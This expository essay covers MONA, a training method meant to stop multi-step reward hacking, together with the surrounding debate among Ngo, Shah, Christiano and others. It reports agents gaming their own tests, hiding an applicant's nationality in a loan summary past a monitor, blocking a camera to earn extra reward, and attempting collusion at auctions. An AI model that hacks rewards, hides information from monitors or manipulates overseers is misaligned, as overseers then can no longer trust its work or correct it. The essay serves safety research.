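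- Ordinary reinforcement learning: E[Σⱼ≥ᵢ γʲ⁻ⁱ rᴵ(sⱼ, aⱼ)]
- Purely myopic training: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ)
- MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later consequence affects the training of an earlier action because it happens and earns a reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-optimization". MONA replaces it with "foresight-via-reward", in which the overseer predicts the consequence and rewards the action for it before seeing whether the prediction comes true. MONA therefore depends on Carlsmith's distinction between consequences that affect training by happening and those a supervisor only forecasts.

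The agent still works through the whole task during training. The developers then cut the record of each run into single steps, add the approval reward to each, and apply an ordinary training update as if every step were a complete episode.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. The developers reward it for correct tests and for code that passes them, but the test reward counts only a tenth as much. In this example, which uses invented scores, thorough tests earn 0.09 and trivial ones earn 0.08, because the overseer finds the trivial tests slightly odd. The agent's code then passes 70 percent of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial.

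| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the code | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| MONA credits the test-writing step with | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With MONA, the agent learns to write thorough tests instead of the trivial ones it learns to write in ordinary training. This requires the overseer to rate trivial tests slightly lower than thorough ones, but not to know that trivial tests are the first half of a hack. In the ransomware example, an overseer who sees no reason to compress a file gives no extra approval for compressing it, so MONA doesn't teach the agent to do so.

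### The theorem and its limits

The paper's main theorem uses control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable when it can earn reward by influencing that variable. When an ordinary agent acts, it has this incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has it over the present state, its immediate reward and the approval it receives, but not over later states and rewards.

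The proof uses a causal influence diagram. The agent's action still affects later states, and those states still affect later rewards. But MONA doesn't count later rewards toward the present action, so no path through a later state leads to anything the agent is optimizing. This holds only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waited to see the result before giving approval, a path would run from the action through the result to the approval, and the agent would again have an incentive to influence the result.

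Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the total future reward an expert would be expected to earn by taking over afterwards. An agent that perfectly optimizes MONA's objective then picks the action at each step that would be best if the expert took over from there. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, such an agent earns at least as much as the expert on average, and its policy is optimal if the expert's is.

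They couldn't prove that a shorter horizon always means less reward or fewer hacks. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths and then receives three rewards:

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, which is the better one. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A myopic agent can find a long reward hack by accident in the same way, if its first step looks good for some other reason. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, and unlikely in practice.

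### Writing tests and then code

In each of the three main experiments, the researchers trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was how far back the training carried those rewards to earlier actions.

The first experiment implements the test-writing example. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model, which the researchers didn't train, scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, but wasn't told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

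The researchers had 1,149 problems and set aside 500 for evaluation. Every problem came with tests that the agent never saw, so they could measure how good the code was. Gemini already solved such problems well, which left little for training to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly changed what it explored. Without the instruction, ordinary training still produced multi-step hacks, while MONA neither hacked nor learned anything new.

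Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary agents scored higher than MONA agents on the tests they had written but lower on the hidden tests. The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better code than at the start, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

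By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was often writing the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, every test used 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The length penalty probably made the hack more attractive, since leaving out the sorting saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to returning a constant.

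The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training, so it didn't avoid the hack just because it never found it. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) asked why the agent hadn't settled on trivial tests, since they are correct and a scorer that judges only correctness should reward them as much as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that with such a scorer, MONA wouldn't push the agent away from trivial tests, and the outcome would depend on which tests the model tended to write to begin with. He thinks the model that scored the tests also implicitly favored more comprehensive ones. The team never ran the experiment with a scorer that measured only correctness.

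Lindner defends the set-up as a reasonable model of a human who can't fully evaluate a set of tests but finds ten identical ones strange. That seems plausible for this task. The set-up also means that the experiment shows MONA working when the overseer slightly disfavours the first step of a hack, and provides no evidence about cases where the overseer is indifferent.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality in a summary

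In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash decided whether to grant people a $5,000 loan. It first summarized each application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of the model, read the summary and penalized any reference to nationality, including indirect hints.

To make nationality useful in the generated applications, the researchers first labeled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 percent of these labels at random. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time.

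A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other decision earned −1. An agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used nationality could average 1. A score well above 0.4 was therefore a sign that information about nationality was influencing the decisions.

Over five runs, ordinary agents scored well above this limit, although they received almost no penalties from the monitor. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, also with almost no penalties. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct decision the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

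The ordinary agent seems to have put the information into the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the summary said she had very little disposable income and might not be able to afford the loan. In other cases, the agent made an application look weak by noting that it lacked a credit history, though none of the applications included one.

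This kind of hidden message is called *steganography*. The researchers believe that theirs was the first demonstration of a language model learning it through standard reinforcement learning. However, the monitor may not have caused the agent to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent received more reward for discussing nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the summary without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned. The result still shows that an agent may be using forbidden information even when a monitor detects none.

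The researchers also tested whether the hack required the two steps to work together. They gave the trained agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did nearly as well, so the agent was mainly writing summaries that would sway any reader. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had also learned to read its own signals. MONA blocks both forms of the hack because the reward for the decision never reaches the step that writes the summary.

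MONA doesn't stop the agent from learning to read signals that already exist. Filan pointed out that summaries might vary slightly with nationality by accident, and MONA would then reward the agent for noticing this when it made its decision. Lindner thought such a pattern probably existed and that stronger training might find it, although he wasn't sure. He expected accidental leaks to be less of a problem when a hack needs more information than whether someone is Welsh or English.

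The summaries also had to contain enough information for a good decision, even though the first reward covered only nationality. According to Lindner, this worked because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect MONA to perform worse with long applications and short summaries unless the approval also covered how useful the summary was.

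### Blocking a camera

The researchers used the third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, to study longer hacks. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and can push two boxes. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

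Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, and an episode can last up to 50 moves. If the intended solution takes 6 moves and the hack takes 15, for example, the agent receives 0.94 for the first and 1.85 for the second.

The researchers needed an approval reward that didn't favour the hack. They calculated the best policy for an agent that gains 1 for the first box and loses 1 for each box after it. The approval for an action was the reward that this well-behaved policy could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because that policy would never push in a second box.

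They then trained agents that looked between 1 and 50 moves ahead. With a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent pushed a single box into the hole. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera from some starting positions, and then from most of them. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the hacking started at longer horizons.

These agents calculated their policies exactly, without a neural network. The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks and got the same result. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data they released:

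| | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath calculated these from the original team's results and didn't repeat the full training, so they confirm what the team reported but aren't a separate replication.

MONA could have worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is the clearest evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, not only which behaviour the agent tries.

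### How accurate the forecasts have to be

A perfect forecast of what a good policy would achieve makes the task easy, and a developer who had one could copy the policy. The researchers therefore added random errors to the approval reward. With larger errors, an agent that looked only one move ahead often failed to get a box into the hole. An agent that looked further ahead could compensate for the errors by working out more of the solution itself, but looking too far ahead led it to the hack.

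Agents did well without hacking at a range of horizons between these two failures. Worse forecasts narrowed this range, mainly by raising its lower end, because the hack still took the same number of moves. Lindner gave 5 to 15 moves as a rough example of a range that still worked. He told Filan that the errors did much less damage than he had expected.

Poor approval can be worse than none. Without any approval reward, agents had to look further ahead to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which the short horizon protects against hacking and the approval makes the agent competent. Approval based on a bad forecast can therefore weaken the protection without adding much competence.

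Random errors are also relatively harmless, as Lindner acknowledged, because they sometimes favour a hack and sometimes discourage it. But a human overseer may make the same mistake every time, and if that mistake makes the first step of a hack look good, MONA reinforces it. Lindner expected this to be rare but called it an open question.

Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between these estimates. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it pushed in a single box as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that can barely move boxes also has little chance to hack, so the absence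 of hacking is very weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it. One classifier also learned from examples of the hack, so somebody had to be able to recognise it, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

An agent that can't gain from later rewards still has an incentive to make its present action look as good as possible. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The length penalty discouraged it, because a separate rule for every test makes the code long. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such single-step hacks are easier to find and fix, and they count reducing a multi-step problem to a single-step one as progress.

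One reader worried that a capable agent would learn to produce actions that impress the overseer without achieving anything. The reply was that ordinary mistakes in approval needn't ruin an agent. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer wrongly approves of a click on the menu, the overseer can still approve of going back and then of clicking the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient. This reply is more convincing for weak agents, whose errors aren't deliberate, than for agents skilled enough to persuade the overseer.

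MONA also controls only what training rewards. A model may have acquired goals some other way, for example because a particular kind of character made it good at other tasks. It might then reason about its situation and commit its future selves to a harmful plan, even though training never rewarded it for planning.

Another drawback is that MONA agents usually earn less of the reward that developers measure. In the coding and loan experiments this was a good sign, because the ordinary agents earned their extra reward by hacking, but the researchers could tell only because they had hidden tests and altered applications. Without such a check, the MONA agent would look worse to a developer than the ordinary one.

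Sometimes it would be worse. The paper's example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised human experts and turned out to be excellent. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't approve of it. Filan doubted the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some of the openings AI has introduced would be better examples, since people understand them only after looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner found this partly encouraging. People can often recognise a good move or research idea that they wouldn't have thought of, so he expects MONA to be able to produce agents well above human level, though not as good as the best that ordinary training might produce.

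The experiments may also overstate how readily ordinary training produces multi-step hacks. The researchers chose tasks in which such hacks would be easy to observe, and one further task didn't work as they had hoped. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have kept prices low by taking turns to win. The ordinary agents tried various ways of doing this, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers blame this on difficulties with training two agents over long episodes.

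Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the agents of early 2025 because they thought those agents were too weak, and too rarely in charge of anything important, to need it. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

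Lindner described the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize one response at a time and the rater judges how helpful it seems. MONA would change training more for agents that work for hours. Instead of letting an agent work for a day and scoring the result, developers might stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach looks promising. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA on such realistic tasks but hadn't managed to, partly because the agents available when they began the project were too weak to train on them.

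## How approval brings back human judgment about long-run outcomes

MONA moves long-range planning from the optimization to the approval reward, so anything training teaches the agent about the distant future has to come from the overseer. The approval reward combines an estimate of what an action will lead to with a value judgment about how good that would be. Later events could show that the estimate was wrong, but the overseer still has to make the value judgment, which a short episode had seemed to make unnecessary.

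### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

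Christiano accepted this loss of skill because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it. But if Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice. Hugh can also judge the options when a decision comes up, so he doesn't have to describe a good future in advance.

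Hugh's ratings still reflect his values. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. Arthur's choice changes because the ratings now reflect how bad Hugh thinks a collapse is compared with a longer drive.

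Christiano also had to decide how long Hugh should think. He worried that after thinking for a very long time, Hugh might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He preferred something closer to what a person would say after a few hours at their desk.

### Who has to look ahead

The best-known objection comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues cite when they discuss MONA's limitations. Ngo points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor only has to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which earlier actions contributed to it. If an agent sends an email, the supervisor can give that action a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. In myopic training, the supervisor has to decide at once whether sending the email was a good idea. Ngo concludes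 that the supervisor would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

He also doubted that this effort makes the agent safer, because anyone can convert approval into an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the equivalent reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of R has the same best policy as one that maximizes M at every step.

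We can check this with the can-collecting robot. With γ = 0.9, the far-sighted score for recharging on a low battery is about 15.25, and the best score on a high battery is about 16.95. The formula gives 15.25 − 0.9 × 16.95, or roughly 0, which is the original reward for recharging. For waiting on a low battery, it gives 14.23 − 0.9 × 15.25, or about 0.5, which is the original reward of half a can. Reasoning about the future is therefore as useful to a robot trained myopically on the far-sighted scores as it is to one trained in the ordinary way on cans.

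Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, accepted the equivalence but pointed out that people give neither perfect approval nor perfect rewards. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the best way to earn it, but he expected small mistakes in approval to be mostly harmless. He cited an AI that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned more points than finishing the race. A person rating each move wouldn't have approved of going in circles.

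Ngo replied that useful approval would have the same problem. Suppose a supervisor approves of actions according to how many berries they are likely to bring in. Power helps an agent collect berries, so an accurate supervisor would approve of actions that gain power. Shah thought the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that a supervisor who could recognise such an attempt could also penalise it in an ordinary reward.

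Much of their disagreement was about how people judge actions. Ngo thought a supervisor could rate an unfamiliar strategy only by predicting its results and deciding how good they were. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, usually without adding up the consequences first. If Shah is right, approval may require less forecasting than Ngo supposed. It would still require values, because refusing to kill the patient is a moral judgment whether or not it rests on a prediction.

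### Whether a step is easier to judge than a scheme

Ngo's main example is an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue. If he imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade him. When Filan put the example to David Lindner, he added that the supervisor might instead miss the propaganda and approve the paragraph because he expects the book to sell well. In either case, myopic training rewards the first step of a long-term plan.

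The supervisor could protect himself by imagining the rest of the book only roughly. Ngo thought a supervisor who did this couldn't train an agent for demanding work. A supervisor who approves particular nuts and bolts months before anyone assembles a rocket has to foresee in detail how the parts will fit. Ngo doubted that a supervisor's forecasts would be precise enough for the rocket but too vague to reproduce the propaganda. The argument seems stronger for novels than for rockets, because an engineer can check whether a bolt will hold without reading anything written to persuade her.

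Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, reply that judging a proposed step is easier than detecting a long scheme. If an agent has ten options at each step, an overseer has ten actions to consider for one step but ten billion possible sequences for ten steps. In many of these sequences, an early action could interfere with the evaluation of a later one. A single step also usually has less effect on the world, and they expect most single-step hacks to produce useless rather than dangerous behaviour.

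The overseer also doesn't have to uncover the scheme, as long as she rates its first step below the honest alternative. This answers the worry about detection well, but Ngo's other complaint remains, because the overseer still needs foresight to know which honest steps are worth taking. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that each step towards a harmful hack might be the one that seems best to people, as it is in the novel.

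### Six ways to construct approval

The foresight the overseer needs and the protection MONA gives both depend on how she arrives at her rating. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly in order from safest to least safe.

Suppose a clinic scores its purchasing agent each month on the money it saves, with a large penalty for every shortage in the supplier's report. One supplier records late deliveries as "rescheduled", and these don't count as shortages. The agent can get a high score by switching to this supplier and then ordering too little. Switching saves nothing by itself, and ordering too little from the old supplier would bring penalties, so the hack needs both steps. The clinic's manager has to decide how much to approve of the switch.

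1. **The overseer's own plan.** The manager predicts how she would finish the month herself. She would order the usual amounts, so the switch gains nothing and she gives it no extra approval. This is one of the safest methods, but the agent gets credit only for steps that would help her carry out a plan of her own.
2. **The overseer's forecast of the agent's progress.** She predicts how useful the switch will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. She can now approve of a plan that she couldn't carry out, provided she sees why the step helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right method in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.
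3. **A better forecaster.** She asks a research team, or sets up a prediction market in which people bet on the agent's score. Traders who notice the "rescheduled" deliveries will bet on a high score, and they don't have to tell her why.
4. **The overseer's simulated result.** She finishes the month herself in a realistic simulator, or in the real clinic, and uses the score she gets. The agent now gains by nudging her, for example by filling in the new supplier's order form with low quantities that she may not check.
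5. **The agent's simulated result.** The agent finishes the month in the simulator. If the simulator is accurate, the agent can complete the hack there, and the switch gets the credit. The manager is protected only if the simulator leaves out something the hack needs, such as the way the supplier labels late deliveries.
6. **The real result.** She waits until the month ends and calculates the approval from the final score, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no benefit.

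With the prediction market, the hack can return even though nobody has observed the result of the switch, because the traders accurately forecast a faulty score. Carlsmith's perfect forecaster of coins raised the same possibility.

So the manager can't make approval safe just by refusing to look at results. She also has to ask whether the switch would be good for the clinic, which is a different question from whether it would score well. To answer it, she must understand what the clinic needs, independently of what the score measures.

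### Why safety falls as outcomes enter the approval

*Outcome dependence* is how much the approval depends on what the action actually led to. Greater outcome dependence generally raises measured rewards, because real outcomes contain information that the overseer lacks. However, those outcomes also include the gains from hacks she has never thought of.

Take the earlier example of an agent that writes tests and then code, and suppose the overseer adds a fraction λ of the later code reward to her own rating of the tests:

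- Thorough tests: 0.09 + 0.70λ
- Trivial tests: 0.08 + 1.00λ

Trivial tests score higher once λ is above about 3 percent. If the overseer gave them 0.03 instead of 0.08, the threshold would be 20 percent. The more strongly the overseer objects to the first step, therefore, the more outcome dependence is safe. At λ = 1, the agent gets the same credit as in ordinary training.

An overseer can do something similar without a formula. Ngo used "semi-myopia" for training in which the algorithm still looks only one step ahead, but the overseer watches the whole run before rating each action. If twenty actions gradually persuade her that the final state is wonderful, she will approve of all twenty. The agent then learns the same manipulation it would have learned from a high reward at the end.

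Farquhar and colleagues tested a less obvious form of outcome dependence in their loan task, where an agent summarizes an application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. They trained the agent with MONA but took the approval from a *frozen* policy, which training doesn't change. The frozen policy read the summary and decided on the loan, and the quality of that decision determined the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decision didn't affect the reward for the summary, so the agent had no reason to arrange signals with its future self.

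The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality anyway, through the tone of the summary, and the tone swayed the frozen decision maker. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the loan decisions changed too. Because nationality predicted the right decision better than cash flow did, a summary that conveyed it could earn more approval.

Like the manager who finishes the month herself, the frozen policy can complete the hack without knowing about it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences in the world. This also rules out several existing methods that automatically generate feedback for each step by working backwards from the final result.

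The experiment shows that one kind of outcome dependence can bring the hack back in one two-step task. Nobody has yet compared all six methods in a realistic setting. Heath started on this with *Camera Dropbox*, the small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to earn extra reward. Heath's code lets researchers switch between exact, noisy and deliberately misspecified forecasts, and two kinds of learned classifier.

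With the best learned approval, the agent avoided hacking but rarely did what the designers intended. It trained for only 1,536 steps, and with more training it might have become competent or started to hack. Heath tested only variants of this one environment.

Heath's classifiers are also hard to place among the six methods. They learned from sampled runs to predict how a run would end, so their approval depends on past outcomes but not on the outcome of the action they are rating. Heath left approval from simulated outcomes to future work. The claim that safety falls as approval depends more on outcomes has a clear rationale, but the evidence doesn't yet show how quickly safety falls.

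### Showing the overseer less

Designers can go further and prevent an action from affecting even its own rating. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, including Ngo, proposed *decoupled approval*, in which the agent selects two actions independently, carries out one, and has the overseer rate the other.

Suppose an agent can either do its work or tamper with the overseer's screen so that every rating comes out as 10. The honest ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and the agent does each half the time. If the overseer rates whatever the agent has just done, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training encourages tampering.

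With decoupled approval, there is a 50 percent chance that the agent has tampered with the screen, whichever action the overseer is rating. Working then gets an average rating of 5.5 (half of 1 plus half of 10), and tampering gets 5 (half of 0 plus half of 10). Training favours working because the tampering raises the rating of both actions.

This protection fails if the tampering affects some ratings more than others. Suppose tampering reverses the honest ratings, so that the screen shows 0 for working and 1 for tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, working gets an average rating of 1 − p and tampering gets p. Training then encourages tampering once the agent does it more than half the time. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in spirit to MONA, but say it relies on stronger assumptions.

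An overseer who doesn't see the results of an action is harder to manipulate, but she also has less information to judge it by. She has to rate an action the agent may never have carried out. As Ngo pointed out, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft, and easier to judge a business idea after someone has tried it.

Liang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an AI's answer. For example, if a chatbot tells a shopper what they want to hear, the rater would see in the simulation that the shopper bought the wrong product. Farquhar and colleagues agree that flattery is a problem, but they warn that feedback in hindsight can bring back multi-step hacks, as it did with the frozen policy. They would hide the outcomes from raters and deal with flattery in some other way.

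A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues takes a position in between and would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see what happens immediately after each action, but nothing later. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the wrong link, the overseer sees the wrong page appear. This should prevent many simple mistakes while leaving the agent little room to scheme. An overseer who wants to see further has to decide whether she is more worried about approving useless actions or about being manipulated.

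### How the overseer's scoring can determine the agent's decision theory

An overseer who sees only the action has to work out what it implies about the world. Her method can also determine how the agent behaves in problems where causal and evidential reasoning lead to different choices. In the paper on approval-directed agency, Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem, with the usual amounts in the boxes and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time.

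In the first version, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made and bases the reward on that, so her views on decision theory don't matter. A causal agent takes both boxes, and an evidential agent takes one.

In the second version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, and somebody secretly invests the money in something she values. An evidential overseer estimates that taking one box yields $900,000 and taking both yields $101,000. A causal overseer ignores what the choice reveals about the contents of the opaque box. If she thinks the million is there with probability q, she scores one box at 1,000,000q and both boxes at 1,000,000q + 1,000. The agent picks the option with the higher score, so its choice depends on which decision theory the overseer uses.

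| Agent and overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, causal overseer | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential agent, evidential overseer | One box | One box |

Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer agrees with an evidential overseer that the million probably isn't there. But if she bases her scores on that belief, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both, she has to give scores that she thinks are inaccurate.

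MONA resembles the second version, because the approval isn't supposed to depend on results. Developers who want an agent to ignore acausal links could therefore score its actions using causal decision theory, whichever decision theory the agent follows. An overseer who uses evidential decision theory could unintentionally train the agent to take those links into account, as in the button example.

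Oesterheld considers only single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation and knows how the overseer scores it. The proofs also leave out the logical link between exact copies, though Oesterheld expects the results to extend to it. Real overseers often see both the action and some of its consequences, and designers then have to make sure that the agent and the overseer follow the same theory. An overseer who gives rewards before seeing any consequences also gives less accurate ones, which may slow learning.

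### How large a step may be

MONA doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in one step, so its safety depends partly on how large a step is. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be safely smaller than one in which the agent could have an "unacceptably dangerous effect". They note that most tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website.

A natural unit isn't always a safe one. A single request to a website can look up a bus timetable, and an equally short one can delete a hospital's appointment records. Developers need to know what the agent could bring about in one step, which is a hard technical question. Farquhar and colleagues think that a long step may be safe for a weak agent, but that a vastly superhuman one might need very short steps, and they don't know how short. Developers also need to decide which of those effects they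 would accept, and this is a question about values that measuring the agent's abilities can't answer.

Making every step tiny isn't a good solution either, because an overseer has to rate each one, and approval can come from sources as expensive as a research project. One reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each. Three AI models would spend 10,000 tokens debating every action, or about a thousand tokens of debate per token of action. The reply recommended much larger steps for such a weak agent, perhaps a hundred basic actions at a time. Tiny steps also make the overseer rely more on forecasts, since a single click has little value apart from what follows it.

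Developers can also keep the step size fixed and let the training look a few steps ahead. In what Farquhar and colleagues call *M-step myopia*, the agent at step i maximizes

E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ rᴵ(sⱼ, aⱼ)] + rᴬ(sₖ, aₖ)

where j runs from i to i + M, and k is the step after that. Training counts the immediate rewards for the present step and the next M steps, then relies on the overseer's approval for everything later. This horizon differs from a discount rate because it ends abruptly. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, a reward 50 steps away still has a weight of about 0.005, so a takeover worth 1,000 points would add about 5 to the value of the present action. With M = 10, it adds nothing directly.

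Reward that comes too late to be credited to an action can still affect it indirectly. Suppose each step is a day and M is 1, so Monday's action gets credit for Tuesday's reward, and Tuesday's action for Wednesday's. The agent therefore acts on Tuesday partly to prepare for Wednesday, and training fits Monday's action to that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict, but they expect them to be less dangerous than those of ordinary long-range optimization.

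Lengthening the horizon has much the same effect as making each step larger. In both cases, the agent can learn more from results and depends less on the overseer's foresight, but it has more room to carry out a hack. Developers choosing M still have to decide how much an agent can do before a person judges whether its actions were a good idea.

### What Move 37 would have needed

Requiring an overseer to foresee the value of a step before approving it may rule out good steps. A human overseer might never have approved AlphaGo's Move 37, for example. Ngo thought that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had needed to understand the advantages of each of its moves before training it to that level.

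Ordinary training suits Go because the rules determine exactly who has won, so a strange move that keeps winning games is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues point out that on a less well-defined task, a strange strategy that earns a high reward may be a discovery or an exploit. They don't think people can always tell which it is, or even realise that they need to ask. MONA discourages the agent from learning such strategies at all, so it gives up the discoveries along with the exploits.

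Overseers can recover some of these discoveries. An agent could explain why an unusual step is good before the overseer rates it. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can also use the explanation to mislead. Shah's answer to Ngo was to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having AI systems debate the options in front of a human judge. The agent could then learn any strategy that the judge and debaters could together recognise as good.

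A commenter on the MONA post described a version of this in which two AI debaters argue about which step to take next. The commenter would tell the human rater to prefer many small steps that each make sense over one leap the rater can't follow, even when the leap is correct. Such a rater would deliberately reject Move 37. In Go, this rule would exclude some brilliant moves and prevent nothing worse than a lost game. In drug design, it might deprive patients of a treatment that no human would have thought of, or protect them from a harm that no human would have noticed in time.
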